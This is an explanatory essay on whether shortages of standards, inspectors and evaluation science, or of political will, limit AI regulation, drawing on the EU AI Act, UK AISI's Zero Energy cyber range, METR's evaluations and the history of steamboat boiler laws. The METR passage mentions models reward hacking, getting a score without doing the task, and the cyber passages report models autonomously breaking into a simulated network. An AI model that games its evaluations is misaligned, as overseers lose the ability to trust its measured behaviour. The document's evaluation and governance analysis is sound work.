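# Regulatory capacity and AI governance: how far shortages of standards, inspectors and evaluation science limit regulation

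## What a regulator needs before it can apply a rule

AI governance is the work of steering how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, technical standards, inspection and agreements. For some years it consisted mostly of principles and voluntary promises, but binding rules have begun to appear as well. A leading example is the European Union's AI Act. The EU published it in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in August 2028. Officials and experts still have to decide what compliance with such a law means in practice, check whether companies comply, and act when they do not.

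Applying a rule takes regulatory capacity, meaning standards, skilled staff and measurement methods. A food inspectorate has capacity if it has a written limit for a toxin, a laboratory that can detect the toxin and people to collect samples. With only the limit, it could not check whether food complies. Applying a rule also takes political will, meaning the readiness of those in power to grant a regulator legal powers and money and to let it use them. A minister who funds the laboratory but tells inspectors not to inspect the largest dairy is short of political will.

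Many governments that want to regulate advanced AI are short of both legal powers and the means to check whether companies comply. People disagree about which shortage holds governments back more, and the answer affects where effort should go. Newly trained inspectors can do little if no legislature will give them powers, and even a strict statute has little effect if nobody can tell whether a company has broken it.

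### One duty, from statute to sanction

Suppose a government wants developers to find out whether their AI models help people carry out cyberattacks. The AI Act already contains a duty that covers this in general terms. This duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. If such a model carries "systemic risk", the provider must evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The provider must also test the model adversarially, which means deliberately trying to make it cause harm. Other duties are to assess and reduce the risks and to report to the authorities without undue delay (activemind.legal, *Article 55*).

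Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. The definition mentions public security but not hacking, and it sets no numerical threshold. A lawyer can argue that the duty covers a model able to break into company networks, but a company that wants to comply still does not know which tests to run, how many times to run them, or what result should worry it.

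A technical standard fills that gap. It is an agreed document that turns a general requirement into steps or measurements that somebody can check. A standard for the cyberattack duty might specify the kind of simulated network to use, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the success rate that counts as an alarm. In Europe the strongest type is the harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and the Commission then references in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law takes them to meet the matching requirement unless somebody shows otherwise. According to the Commission, this puts the burden of proof on public authorities. If a harmonised standard called for fifty attempts on a given network and a developer had run all fifty properly, the authority would have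 to show that this was not enough.

No such standard exists for the cyberattack duty. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. Standards lag is the time from a technology's first wide use, or from a formal request, to a usable standard. The Commission requested standards in May 2023 for high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as safety components in products. The standards bodies missed two deadlines before publishing a first standard in October 2026.

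Once a standard exists, either the maker or an outside body has to check the product against it, a process called conformity assessment. The outside body is often a notified body, a private or public organisation that an EU state has approved to do this. For instance, a firm that sells an AI component for the safety system of a lift may need a notified body to examine it before sale. For general-purpose models, the Act requires the provider to do the evaluation, so a developer tests its own model for cyber risk and the authority reviews the developer's work.

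The quality of the test is therefore decisive. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. One of the most thorough public examples for cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. This research organisation within the British government's science and technology ministry tests leading models before and after release. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which it published in December, describes its hardest cyber range so far, a simulated computer network that testers can attack without hurting anyone.

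Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers planted no weak path for a model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

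Such scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing to bring out a model's full ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by an American nonprofit that tests AI models, describes the work involved. METR's staff first give the model a scaffold, software that provides tools and manages its steps, and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks until the setup no longer causes failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. In principle the runs take a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs for reward hacks, where the model got the score without doing the task. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. A tester who skips these steps will usually understate what a model can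 do, and a regulator relying on that test might clear a model that a patient attacker could misuse.

Then a trained person has to judge the result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives three reasons to interpret twelve successes out of twelve with care: the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards is right for testing what a thief with a stolen copy could do, but wrong for testing what an ordinary customer can do today. Only someone who knows how intrusions unfold can estimate how much the head start and the missing defenders mattered. Constantin reports that UK AISI judged its findings to bear out the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gives the two models for their hacking ability. That rating uses OpenAI's own threshold,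 and no public standard supplied another.

Zero Energy also leaves part of the duty untested. It measured what a model can do alone, whereas a rule about *helping* attackers also concerns how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Methods for measuring this difference, called uplift, are still in draft. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking comments on a guide to uplift evaluations until February 2027. This work is part of evaluation science, a young field that develops methods to make tests valid, repeatable and relevant to real risk. NIST staff wrote that many current evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured, let alone of whether the measurement is valid.

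Finally, a rule needs an authority with the legal powers to enforce it. For general-purpose models in the EU, this is the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but enforcement, including fines for these providers, started only a year later. Providers may have these duties even for models they keep in-house. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service has legally placed the model on the market. An exception covers purely internal uses, but never for models with systemic risk.

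UK AISI has no comparable powers. Like most AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on them, it can publish, warn and persuade. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, arguing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risks they all face. Nobody in Britain could order the developer to do anything based on the test alone.

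The American counterpart, CAISSI, is in a similar position. It is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and sits within NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST records that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's page under its present name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its staff make voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards, and lead unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

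The law behind this one duty is European, the most informative test is British, and the threshold comes from a company in California.

### How fast the models change

All of these steps take time, and the models change in the meantime. The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. For example, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models.

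Intervals between model releases are short. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 59 days later, on 14 August. An evaluation like METR's, which takes one to two weeks, would use between an eighth and a quarter of that interval, and METR says it lacks the capacity to test every notable model.

The best-known measure of the trend is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's first paper on it, in March 2025, found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* with more realistic uncertainty about how long the human experts take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible systematic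 error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is awkward for a regulator, because a legal threshold requires a reliable estimate of the horizon's length, and the data give a more reliable estimate of its growth rate.

That pace has probably risen. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as finding that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to a notice in the report. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities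 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In April 2026 UK AISI reported the first model to complete an attack on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. By mid-November two models had beaten Zero Energy, a range with much stronger defences, the first time the institute tried them on it. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Such abilities also spread beyond the companies that a regulator can most easily reach. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap was six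 to ten months.

### Telling a shortage of capacity from a shortage of will

Each step in applying a rule depends on both capacity and will, so finding a shortage of one does not show that it is the shortage that matters. The one that matters is the binding constraint, meaning the shortage whose relief would change the outcome if everything else stayed the same. In a bakery with plenty of flour but only one small oven, the oven is the binding constraint, and delivering more flour will not produce more bread.

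To tell whether capacity or political will is limiting AI regulation, a government can ask if increasing one while the other stayed the same would change the outcome. If this is true of only one, that one is the limit. If it is true of both, progress on either helps. If it is true of neither, then neither is enough alone. For example, in a country with no statute and no tests, a new law would be unenforceable and new tests would have no legal effect.

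For the cyberattack duty, Britain can already run a demanding test, but its ministers are still exploring what the law should add. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) announced that the government would consider stronger protections and ways to report serious AI incidents. A second Zero Energy would not lead to a sanction in Britain, but a statute might. The EU has the statute and the fines but not the standard, so more capacity seems likely to change the outcome for that link. Either half of this first reading could be wrong. For example, the EU AI Office might be able to act on the Act's general wording without a standard, in which case its restraint would be a matter of will.

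The test is harder to apply than it looks, partly because political will and capacity affect each other. Will can increase capacity, but a government that doubles a regulator's budget today gets experienced inspectors only some years later. An answer therefore has to specify the period it covers, and a shortage that limits regulation this year may result from choices made five years ago. Capacity can also increase will, since a striking test result can move ministers who had shown no interest. The test is also harder to apply because people have incentives to blame shortages. A politician who would rather not regulate can blame missing standards, and an agency that wants a larger budget can blame missing staff. The EU gave the delay in standards as one of its reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems, but that statement alone does not show whether the rules would have started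 on time had the standards been ready.

Each kind of evidence is limited in what it can show, even in principle. Theory can be used to work out the conditions under which capacity would limit regulation, but not whether those conditions hold. The history of older technologies gives a sense of how long standards usually take and what sped them up, but in each case the will to regulate and the capacity to do so changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. Natural experiments, in which staffing or funding changes for reasons unrelated to how firms behave, come closest to holding will fixed while capacity varies, though the firms studied are not AI developers. The records of standards bodies, together with budgets, audits and interviews at AI regulators, show where work stalls, but they cannot prove that filling a vacancy would have changed a decision. Experiments on evaluations address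 a limit that hiring cannot remove, since inspectors learn nothing reliable from an invalid test, however many of them there are. Cases in which a government had will without capacity, or the reverse, separate the two almost directly, but they are few and people tend to write up the dramatic ones. Trials of substitutes, such as private auditors or AI tools that do part of an inspector's work, test whether something cheap and quick can stand in for scarce public staff. If it can, the staff shortage need not limit regulation for long.

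## Theories of when capacity, and not will, sets the limit

Legal scholars who study new technologies usually start from the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) is about this problem. In his chapter, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, divides it into two parts. Many statutes assume that a technology will stay as it was when legislators wrote them. The legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those statutes have also become slower.

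In one of his examples, about smog, the US Congress in 1990 created a scale of progressively tougher requirements for states that missed the national ozone standard. The scale was based on the standard at the time, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour, but the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the EPA changed both the level and the form of the standard. The scale no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

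Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, identified a similar weakness in the EU's AI Act. The Act defines systemic risk without a number, but Article 51 presumes it in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That threshold stops being a meaningful indicator of risk if companies improve models by having them reason for longer when answering, which adds nothing to the training total. Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether larger training runs had stopped paying off, but the warning holds as long as much of the progress comes from other sources. The Act's drafters avoided the mistake of 1990 by obliging the Commission to keep its criteria up to date, but someone still has to do the updating.

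The theory of the pacing problem groups together quite different failures. Marchant also cites the Delaney Clause, a 1958 US ban on any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon learned that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animal tests at very high doses. The Food and Drug Administration and the EPA tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly stopped them, and Congress changed the statute only in 1996. The agencies had the knowledge and wanted to act, so hiring more toxicologists would not have helped. Marchant's figures on speed, such as counts of patents, journals and transistors, also measure technical activity rather than how much a particular regulator has to relearn. He acknowledges that researchers dispute how far US rulemaking has slowed, and why. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (2025), from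 Georgetown's law school, treats the slowness as something legislators can fix. Its proposals include replacing parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American agencies make rules.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied science and technology policy, described a different problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

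*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a Technology Liberation Front blog post, calls the Collingridge dilemma simply a restatement of the pacing problem. That seems wrong, because the pacing problem would disappear if the technology slowed down, whereas a slow technology can still become entrenched before anyone understands it. The dilemma also involves two shortages. Early on, regulators lack knowledge, which for AI mostly means valid evaluations. Later they lack power, because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, puts it, control runs into "constituencies that have accreted around the technology". So capacity may be the binding constraint on regulating a technology at first, but by the time a government has spent ten years perfecting its tests, the constraint may be political will.

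As a remedy, Collingridge proposed choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and keeping alternatives available. He distrusted large, capital-intensive systems with long lead times, and his cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle. He also warned against relying on a few dominant experts, as regulators did when one scientist's findings in the 1930s led to an erroneous safety threshold for lead. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained who counts as an affected party or how such people would gain influence over those with more power.

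AI challenges his assumption that knowledge arrives with time. If capabilities keep getting harder to measure, the technology could become entrenched before regulators understand it.

### The smallest of four limits

Neither theory identifies the shortage that matters for a given agency in a given year. A simple model helps here. Let one case be one newly released AI model that the regulator checks against a rule. To handle it, the regulator needs a law that covers the model, staff time, a valid test and a standard to compare the result with. If a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another, then, counting everything in cases per year:

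cases handled = the smallest of (legal reach, staff time, valid tests, standards)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers release 30 models a year and each takes six people eight weeks to check, or 48 person-weeks. Checking them all would take 1,440 person-weeks, or about 33 staff working 44 weeks a year. An agency with 20 staff has 880 person-weeks, enough to check 18 models.

| Invented scenario | Law reaches | Staff can check | Valid tests cover | Standards cover | Cases handled |
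|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 staff, broad law | 30 | 18 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| 33 staff, broad law | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 staff, narrow law | 10 | 18 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 33 staff, narrow law | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 33 staff, few valid tests | 30 | 30 | 14 | 30 | 14 |
| 20 staff, tests equally short | 30 | 18 | 18 | 30 | 18 |

Thirteen extra people add twelve cases under the broad law but none under the narrow law, where eleven people would have been enough from the start. In the last row, two limits are equal, so raising only one of them changes nothing.

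The pacing problem fits this account. If releases rise to 40 a year while the staff stays at 20, the share of models the agency checks drops from 60% to 45%, even though nobody has decided to regulate less. Political will affects these limits mainly through legal reach and, more slowly, through the budget. A government can also forbid a fully equipped agency to open cases, which amounts to a fifth limit of zero.

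The model is too rigid in some respects. An agency with 20 people can check 36 models instead of 18 if it spends 24 person-weeks on each rather than 48, so the staff limit depends partly on how thorough the agency decides to be. Cases also differ in importance, so an agency that can handle only 18 releases may cover most of the danger if it picks them well. Political scientists would object most to the model's assumption that the four limits are independent.

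### Who chooses a weak agency

The political scientist Terry Moe wrote in 1989 that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." Wikisum's *Moe*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, summarizes his argument with page-numbered quotations.

In Moe's account, interest groups that win the creation of a new agency know their opponents may hold power after the next election, so they protect the agency by limiting its discretion through a detailed statute, rigid procedures and recourse to the courts. This makes the agency hard for later politicians to redirect, but also clumsier. The losing group usually has enough votes to extract a compromise, and it asks for rights to appeal and delay, openings for politicians to interfere, and "objective" assessments of the consequences of each decision. Presidents then add their own controls. Moe argues that labour unions burdened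 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) with awkward mechanisms meant to force it to act, while business secured a fragmented structure. He analyses the EPA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission in the same way.

If Moe is right, some of the rigidity that Marchant criticizes is deliberate. Congress wrote its inflexible ozone scale after earlier attempts to make states comply had failed, and it did not want to give them discretion. An agency's shortage of staff or usable procedures may also be what its opponents bargained for, in which case calling it a "lack of capacity" hides the cause. But Moe's cases are three American agencies from one wave of regulation, and his theory would need a further explanation for agencies that work well.

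### How weak capacity can reduce will

The political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty study influence running the other way. *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance* presents their formal model and defines capacity as the likelihood that officials' actions produce the outcomes they intend.

1. A legislature passes a law that sets upper and lower bounds on policy. The president can veto it, which leaves the status quo in place.
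2. An official, who may want a different policy, tries to carry out the law. The result misses the intended one by a random error of up to Ω (omega) in either direction, with small errors likelier than large ones. A large Ω means low capacity, as when a pension office pays people who do not qualify.
3. The president or the legislature may still shift the outcome by other means, such as executive rules or court decisions.
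4. If the result falls outside the bounds, there is some chance that the official gets caught and pays a penalty. Politicians see only results, so an honest mistake can bring punishment and a lucky accident can escape it.

Low capacity does damage in two ways. The first is the efficiency loss. Everyone in the model dislikes error, and the expected loss from it, Ω²/6, grows with the square of Ω, which measures how widely an official's errors spread. The second is the compliance effect. An official with good control can avoid the penalty by moving a little towards what the law wants. For an official whose errors spread widely, the same move barely reduces the chance of a breach, so there is little reason to make it. When penalties are modest, the furthest any law can move the official from his or her preferred policy is π/(θΩ), where π is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught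 and θ is twice the chance that the official's result stands. If π and θ are both 1 (invented values), that limit is 0.5 units when Ω is 2 and 0.25 when Ω is 4. Legislators therefore have to accept looser laws when capacity is low, and some laws are no longer worth passing.

Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004) extends the idea to reform and concludes that politicians in low-capacity states have little incentive to improve either the bureaucracy or the courts. An example with invented numbers shows how this might happen. Suppose the legislature, the president and the official all want the same policy, and the status quo is one unit away from it, a loss of 1. Half the time the official's result stands, and otherwise somebody corrects it. The expected loss from a new law is then Ω²/12, which is 0.33 when Ω is 2 and 1.33 when Ω is 4. In the second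 case the expected loss is greater than 1, so nobody passes the law, even though everybody wants the policy. A reform that lowers Ω from 4 to 3.6 reduces the expected loss only to 1.08, so the law still doesn't pass and the politician who paid for the reform gains nothing from it. Tougher penalties are also less effective when Ω is high, since doubling the penalty π adds half as much incentive to comply when Ω is 4 as when it is 2.

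An observer would see no law in that country and conclude that it lacked political will. An unreliable AI evaluation has the same effect as a large Ω, because a regulator that relies on it will clear some dangerous models and block some harmless ones. A legislator who expects these errors has a defensible reason to wait before passing a law.

The chapter contains no empirical test, and its model takes capacity as given. Later work suggests that the trap can be escaped. *From classical to progressive liberalism*, a study of the origins of American agencies, cites Huber and Ting (2021), who expect civil service reform where parties value public goods, and Ting and co-authors (2013), who found that reform was associated with party competition in US states. In Foarta's *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, unlike in the 2004 model, the politician also chooses which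 agency carries out a policy. With that choice, a minister could pass a demanding AI law and assign it to the weakest available regulator.

### The argument applied to AI

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined whether four popular American proposals, disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, were technically and institutionally feasible. A proposal is technically feasible if engineers agree on the methods it needs, and institutionally feasible if the executive branch can develop and enforce it. A rule that every AI system must explain its predictions fails the technical test because existing methods work poorly on modern systems, experts disagree about which methods to use, and explanations can make a model less accurate. Audits fail the institutional test because no federal agency had the position or resources to conduct them,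 and there are doubts about the independence and accuracy of private auditors.

Guha and colleagues deliberately leave out political feasibility, so their argument shows which shortages would limit regulation if Congress were willing to regulate, but not whether it is. They also raise a problem that the four-limits model misses because it counts cases and ignores harm. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots gave students information about potential pandemic pathogens, which contributed to calls to restrict or license language models. Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia yielded substantially similar pointers. A licensing office could therefore be well staffed and still focus on the wrong source of risk. Their comparison used 2023 chatbots and says little about current models, which should be judged by uplift, the help they give beyond what other sources provide.

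Some of the article's questions have since been answered. It is now clear who enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU, but not in the United States. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, the policy brief on the article, estimated that a licensing agency and its standards would take "months, if not years" to establish. Europe's wait for its first standard on high-risk systems suggests it would take years. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment raise a concern similar to the one about auditors' independence.

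*Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes the shortage of standards as a "technical deficit", in which developers lack the detail to know how their systems must perform and words such as "robust" come without operational requirements. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) examines the research that such requirements depend on. It sorts the unsolved problems by six capacities that governance needs and four things it might target. Examples include tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, giving outsiders access without breaching privacy, and verifying a system's properties. Until the missing methods exist, the shortage would persist even under a very willing government.

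Reuel and co-authors made the case for technical talent in a separate position paper, and the need seems to have changed little since 2016. That year, *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* distinguished two shortages of expertise in government: experts were scattered across agencies, and there were too few of them overall. It noted that Congress had let ARPA-E, an energy research agency, hire quickly at competitive salaries, and suggested tailored legislation to do the same for AI. Ten years later, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) still described a talent gap in the AI Office and in national authorities, which was worst for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. If a change in hiring law would fix much of the staff shortage, the fact that it has lasted ten years suggests a lack of will.

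### Predictions that separate the theories

Almost every theory described here is consistent with an agency that has a weak law and half its posts vacant. The theories differ in what they predict will happen when something changes.

If staff time was the tightest limit, hiring under an unchanged law raises the number of cases the agency handles roughly in proportion, until another limit takes over. Moe would expect a smaller increase, because the agency's opponents have shaped its procedures to include appeals and delays that new staff cannot remove. The later section on staffing shocks in other regulated fields is relevant here.

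If Huber and McCarty are right, capacity comes first and legislation follows, probably in a jump once the agency is good enough. Abiri (2025) would expect no such jump. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that since 2022 many policymakers have embraced the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. If that is right, an agency that gets better at finding problems will gain no powers and may lose some. The sidelining of CAISI is a case to check against this prediction.

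Comparing technologies within one country can separate the pacing problem from Moe's account. If the speed of technological change limits regulation, the same government should regulate slow technologies better than fast ones, and statutes with built-in updating should stay effective longer than those without it. If organised opposition is the limit, a slow technology backed by a rich industry should also be poorly regulated. Collingridge's dilemma implies that the limit changes over time. Governments can act early but know too little, and by the time they know enough, the industry is too strong to control.

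Some writers expect neither capacity nor will to matter much. A paper from the Hoover Institution separates rules on how people use AI from rules on the development of more capable systems, and argues that no single jurisdiction can limit which capabilities exist. If so, more inspectors and more political will in one country would not change frontier development, and only joint action by several countries could. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* goes furthest, denying that government has the knowledge, incentives or capacity to regulate AI effectively. The Center is an advocacy think tank, and its claim is the easiest to refute, since a single AI regulator that demonstrably reduced harm would disprove it.

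A small hiring round that achieves nothing is hard to interpret because theories explain it differently. Moe would attribute the failure to sabotage, Huber and McCarty to a capacity threshold that the agency has not yet reached, and the four-limits model to another shortage that limits the agency just as much. A large hiring round, or a broader law with the same staff, would make it much easier to distinguish these explanations.

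## Historical cases: how long technical standards took to follow new technologies

Older technologies offer a check on these theories because many of them now have standards, and historians can describe what happened before those standards existed. The length of the wait depends on which events mark its start and end. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and a boiler explosion first killed people on an American steamboat in 1816. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a strong one in 1852, which was the first that inspectors could properly apply. The lag from Fulton's launch was 31 years to the 1838 law and 45 years to the 1852 law. The lag from the first deaths to the 1852 law was 36 years.

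The lags below run from a technology's first wide use to a standard precise enough for an inspector to apply. Counting from the invention would make every government look slow, since nobody needs a standard for a prototype, and counting from the first disaster would leave out technologies that do their harm gradually. The lags end with a usable standard because engineers may publish a voluntary code years before a law requires it, and a law may exist for years before anybody enforces it. The date of first wide use is a judgement that could be wrong by five or ten years, while formal requests for standards have firmer dates.

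### Explosions that nobody could explain

The historian John Burke gave the best-known account of the steamboat case in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). He argued that mounting deaths and pressure from scientists wore down the American belief that business owners would protect the public out of self-interest. Later researchers accept most of his chronology but dispute his explanation.

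Western steamboats ran on long iron boilers with a fire at one end. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain why these usually burst at or near a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat stopped, while the crew kept making steam to save time on departure. The water level fell, the exposed metal overheated and weakened, and the boiler burst. Engineers knew that explosions were associated with low water, but not why.

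In 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people, and the House of Representatives asked the Treasury how to prevent such accidents. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that the Treasury sent two investigators, but steamboat owners refused to help them. Then the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was studying explosions, and offered to pay for experiments. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache asked for about $1,500. The federal government had never before advanced money for private research.

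Bache's team built a small glass boiler, to watch the water, and a larger iron one. Their experiments disproved many people's belief that water inside a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. When the team injected water, the pressure fell, and more water made it fall further, contrary to a respected engineer's claim that water hitting overheated metal turned at once into explosive steam. They also burst boilers in a quarry by raising the pressure slowly, which refuted the river men's belief that only a sudden jump could burst one. A second group built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

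The work took almost seven years, and the Institute delivered its reports in 1836 and 1837. Bache added a draft law. Mashaw (2008) reports in *Administration and "The Democracy"* that the draft specified the metals, set a minimum thickness for the plates and required a hydrostatic test at three times the working pressure. For this test, the inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps up the pressure, so a weak boiler leaks instead of exploding. The United States therefore had a valid test and a draft standard from 1836.

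Some of this knowledge had been available earlier. France had regulated boilers since 1823, and by 1832 the Institute's journal had printed the French rules in translation. The United States lacked a corps of state engineers like France's to apply such rules. In Philadelphia, a panel advising the city council had recommended boiler tests and a locked safety valve in 1817, but the state legislature ignored the recommendation.

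### Two laws, fourteen years apart

Congress showed little interest in the Institute's draft. Daniel Webster quoted a colleague as saying, "Let the Government attend to its own business". After the Moselle blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people, the House accepted a steamboat bill it had been resisting.

The 1838 Act contained almost no technical detail, and required inspectors to judge whether boilers were "fit for use" without giving any criteria. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and boat owners paid them five dollars to inspect the hull and five to inspect the boilers. Ten years later the Commissioner of Patents collected complaints from customs officers and others, which Mashaw summarises. The judges often lived far from the ports, and hardly anybody understood both hulls and boilers, though the Act expected one person to inspect both. Captains who travelled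 through several districts could choose the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for the fees. The Act also threatened negligent crews with manslaughter charges, but prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years. They won nine, and six of those convicted later had some or all of their penalty remitted. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) counts at least 70 marine explosions between 1841 and 1848, with more than 600 deaths.

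During those years the country had too few inspectors and no legal standard. Lack of technical knowledge no longer explained either gap, because a Senate committee had recommended many of the right rules in 1840. Both gaps resulted from Congress's choice of a cheap system that relied on lawsuits and criminal penalties.

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced most of its earlier steamboat law with an Act of 43 sections. It created nine supervising inspectors at $1,500 a year, plus two local inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers, in each of 25 customs districts. All 59 received salaries instead of fees from owners. The Act limited a new boiler 42 inches across, with quarter-inch plates, to 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors had to test it with water at 165. They also licensed pilots and engineers, and had to give written reasons when they refused a certificate.

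Opposition had weakened by then. Western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, and owners and other businessmen lobbied for the licensing of engineers. The law still included only part of the science. Congress had halved Bache's test pressure without any evidence that Mashaw could find, and parts of the Act were vaguer than the French rules of 1823.

The supervising inspectors first met in October 1852. By 1 January 1853, when the Act took effect, they had drawn up their districts, chosen the test pump, and written rules for pilots and local boards. Sixteen years had passed since Bache's draft, but the inspectorate was working four months after Congress decided to create it. The board complained that pay in some ports was too low to keep competent people, and Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* accused the New York inspectors of laxity. Results seemed better in the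 West. A correspondent whose letter appeared in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* believed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months.

### What the 1852 law achieved

The government reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. But the earlier figure came from newspapers, and Mashaw notes that in the late 1850s newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the earlier figure to account for this still leaves a drop of about 60%.

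Langlois and colleagues built a better measure, explosions and deaths per million person-miles on the western rivers. The explosion rate averaged about 0.044 in 1825–29, 0.008 in 1848–52 and 0.0024 in 1853–57. River travel had therefore become much safer long before any effective law. Boatbuilders had gradually improved the machinery, and around 1850 they adopted a separate pump, nicknamed the "doctor", which kept water flowing while the boat stood at the dock. Multiplying the study's death rates by its mileage gives roughly 238 deaths from explosions in 1852 and 10 in 1853, but the number rose again to about 137 by 1859, when traffic was a third heavier.

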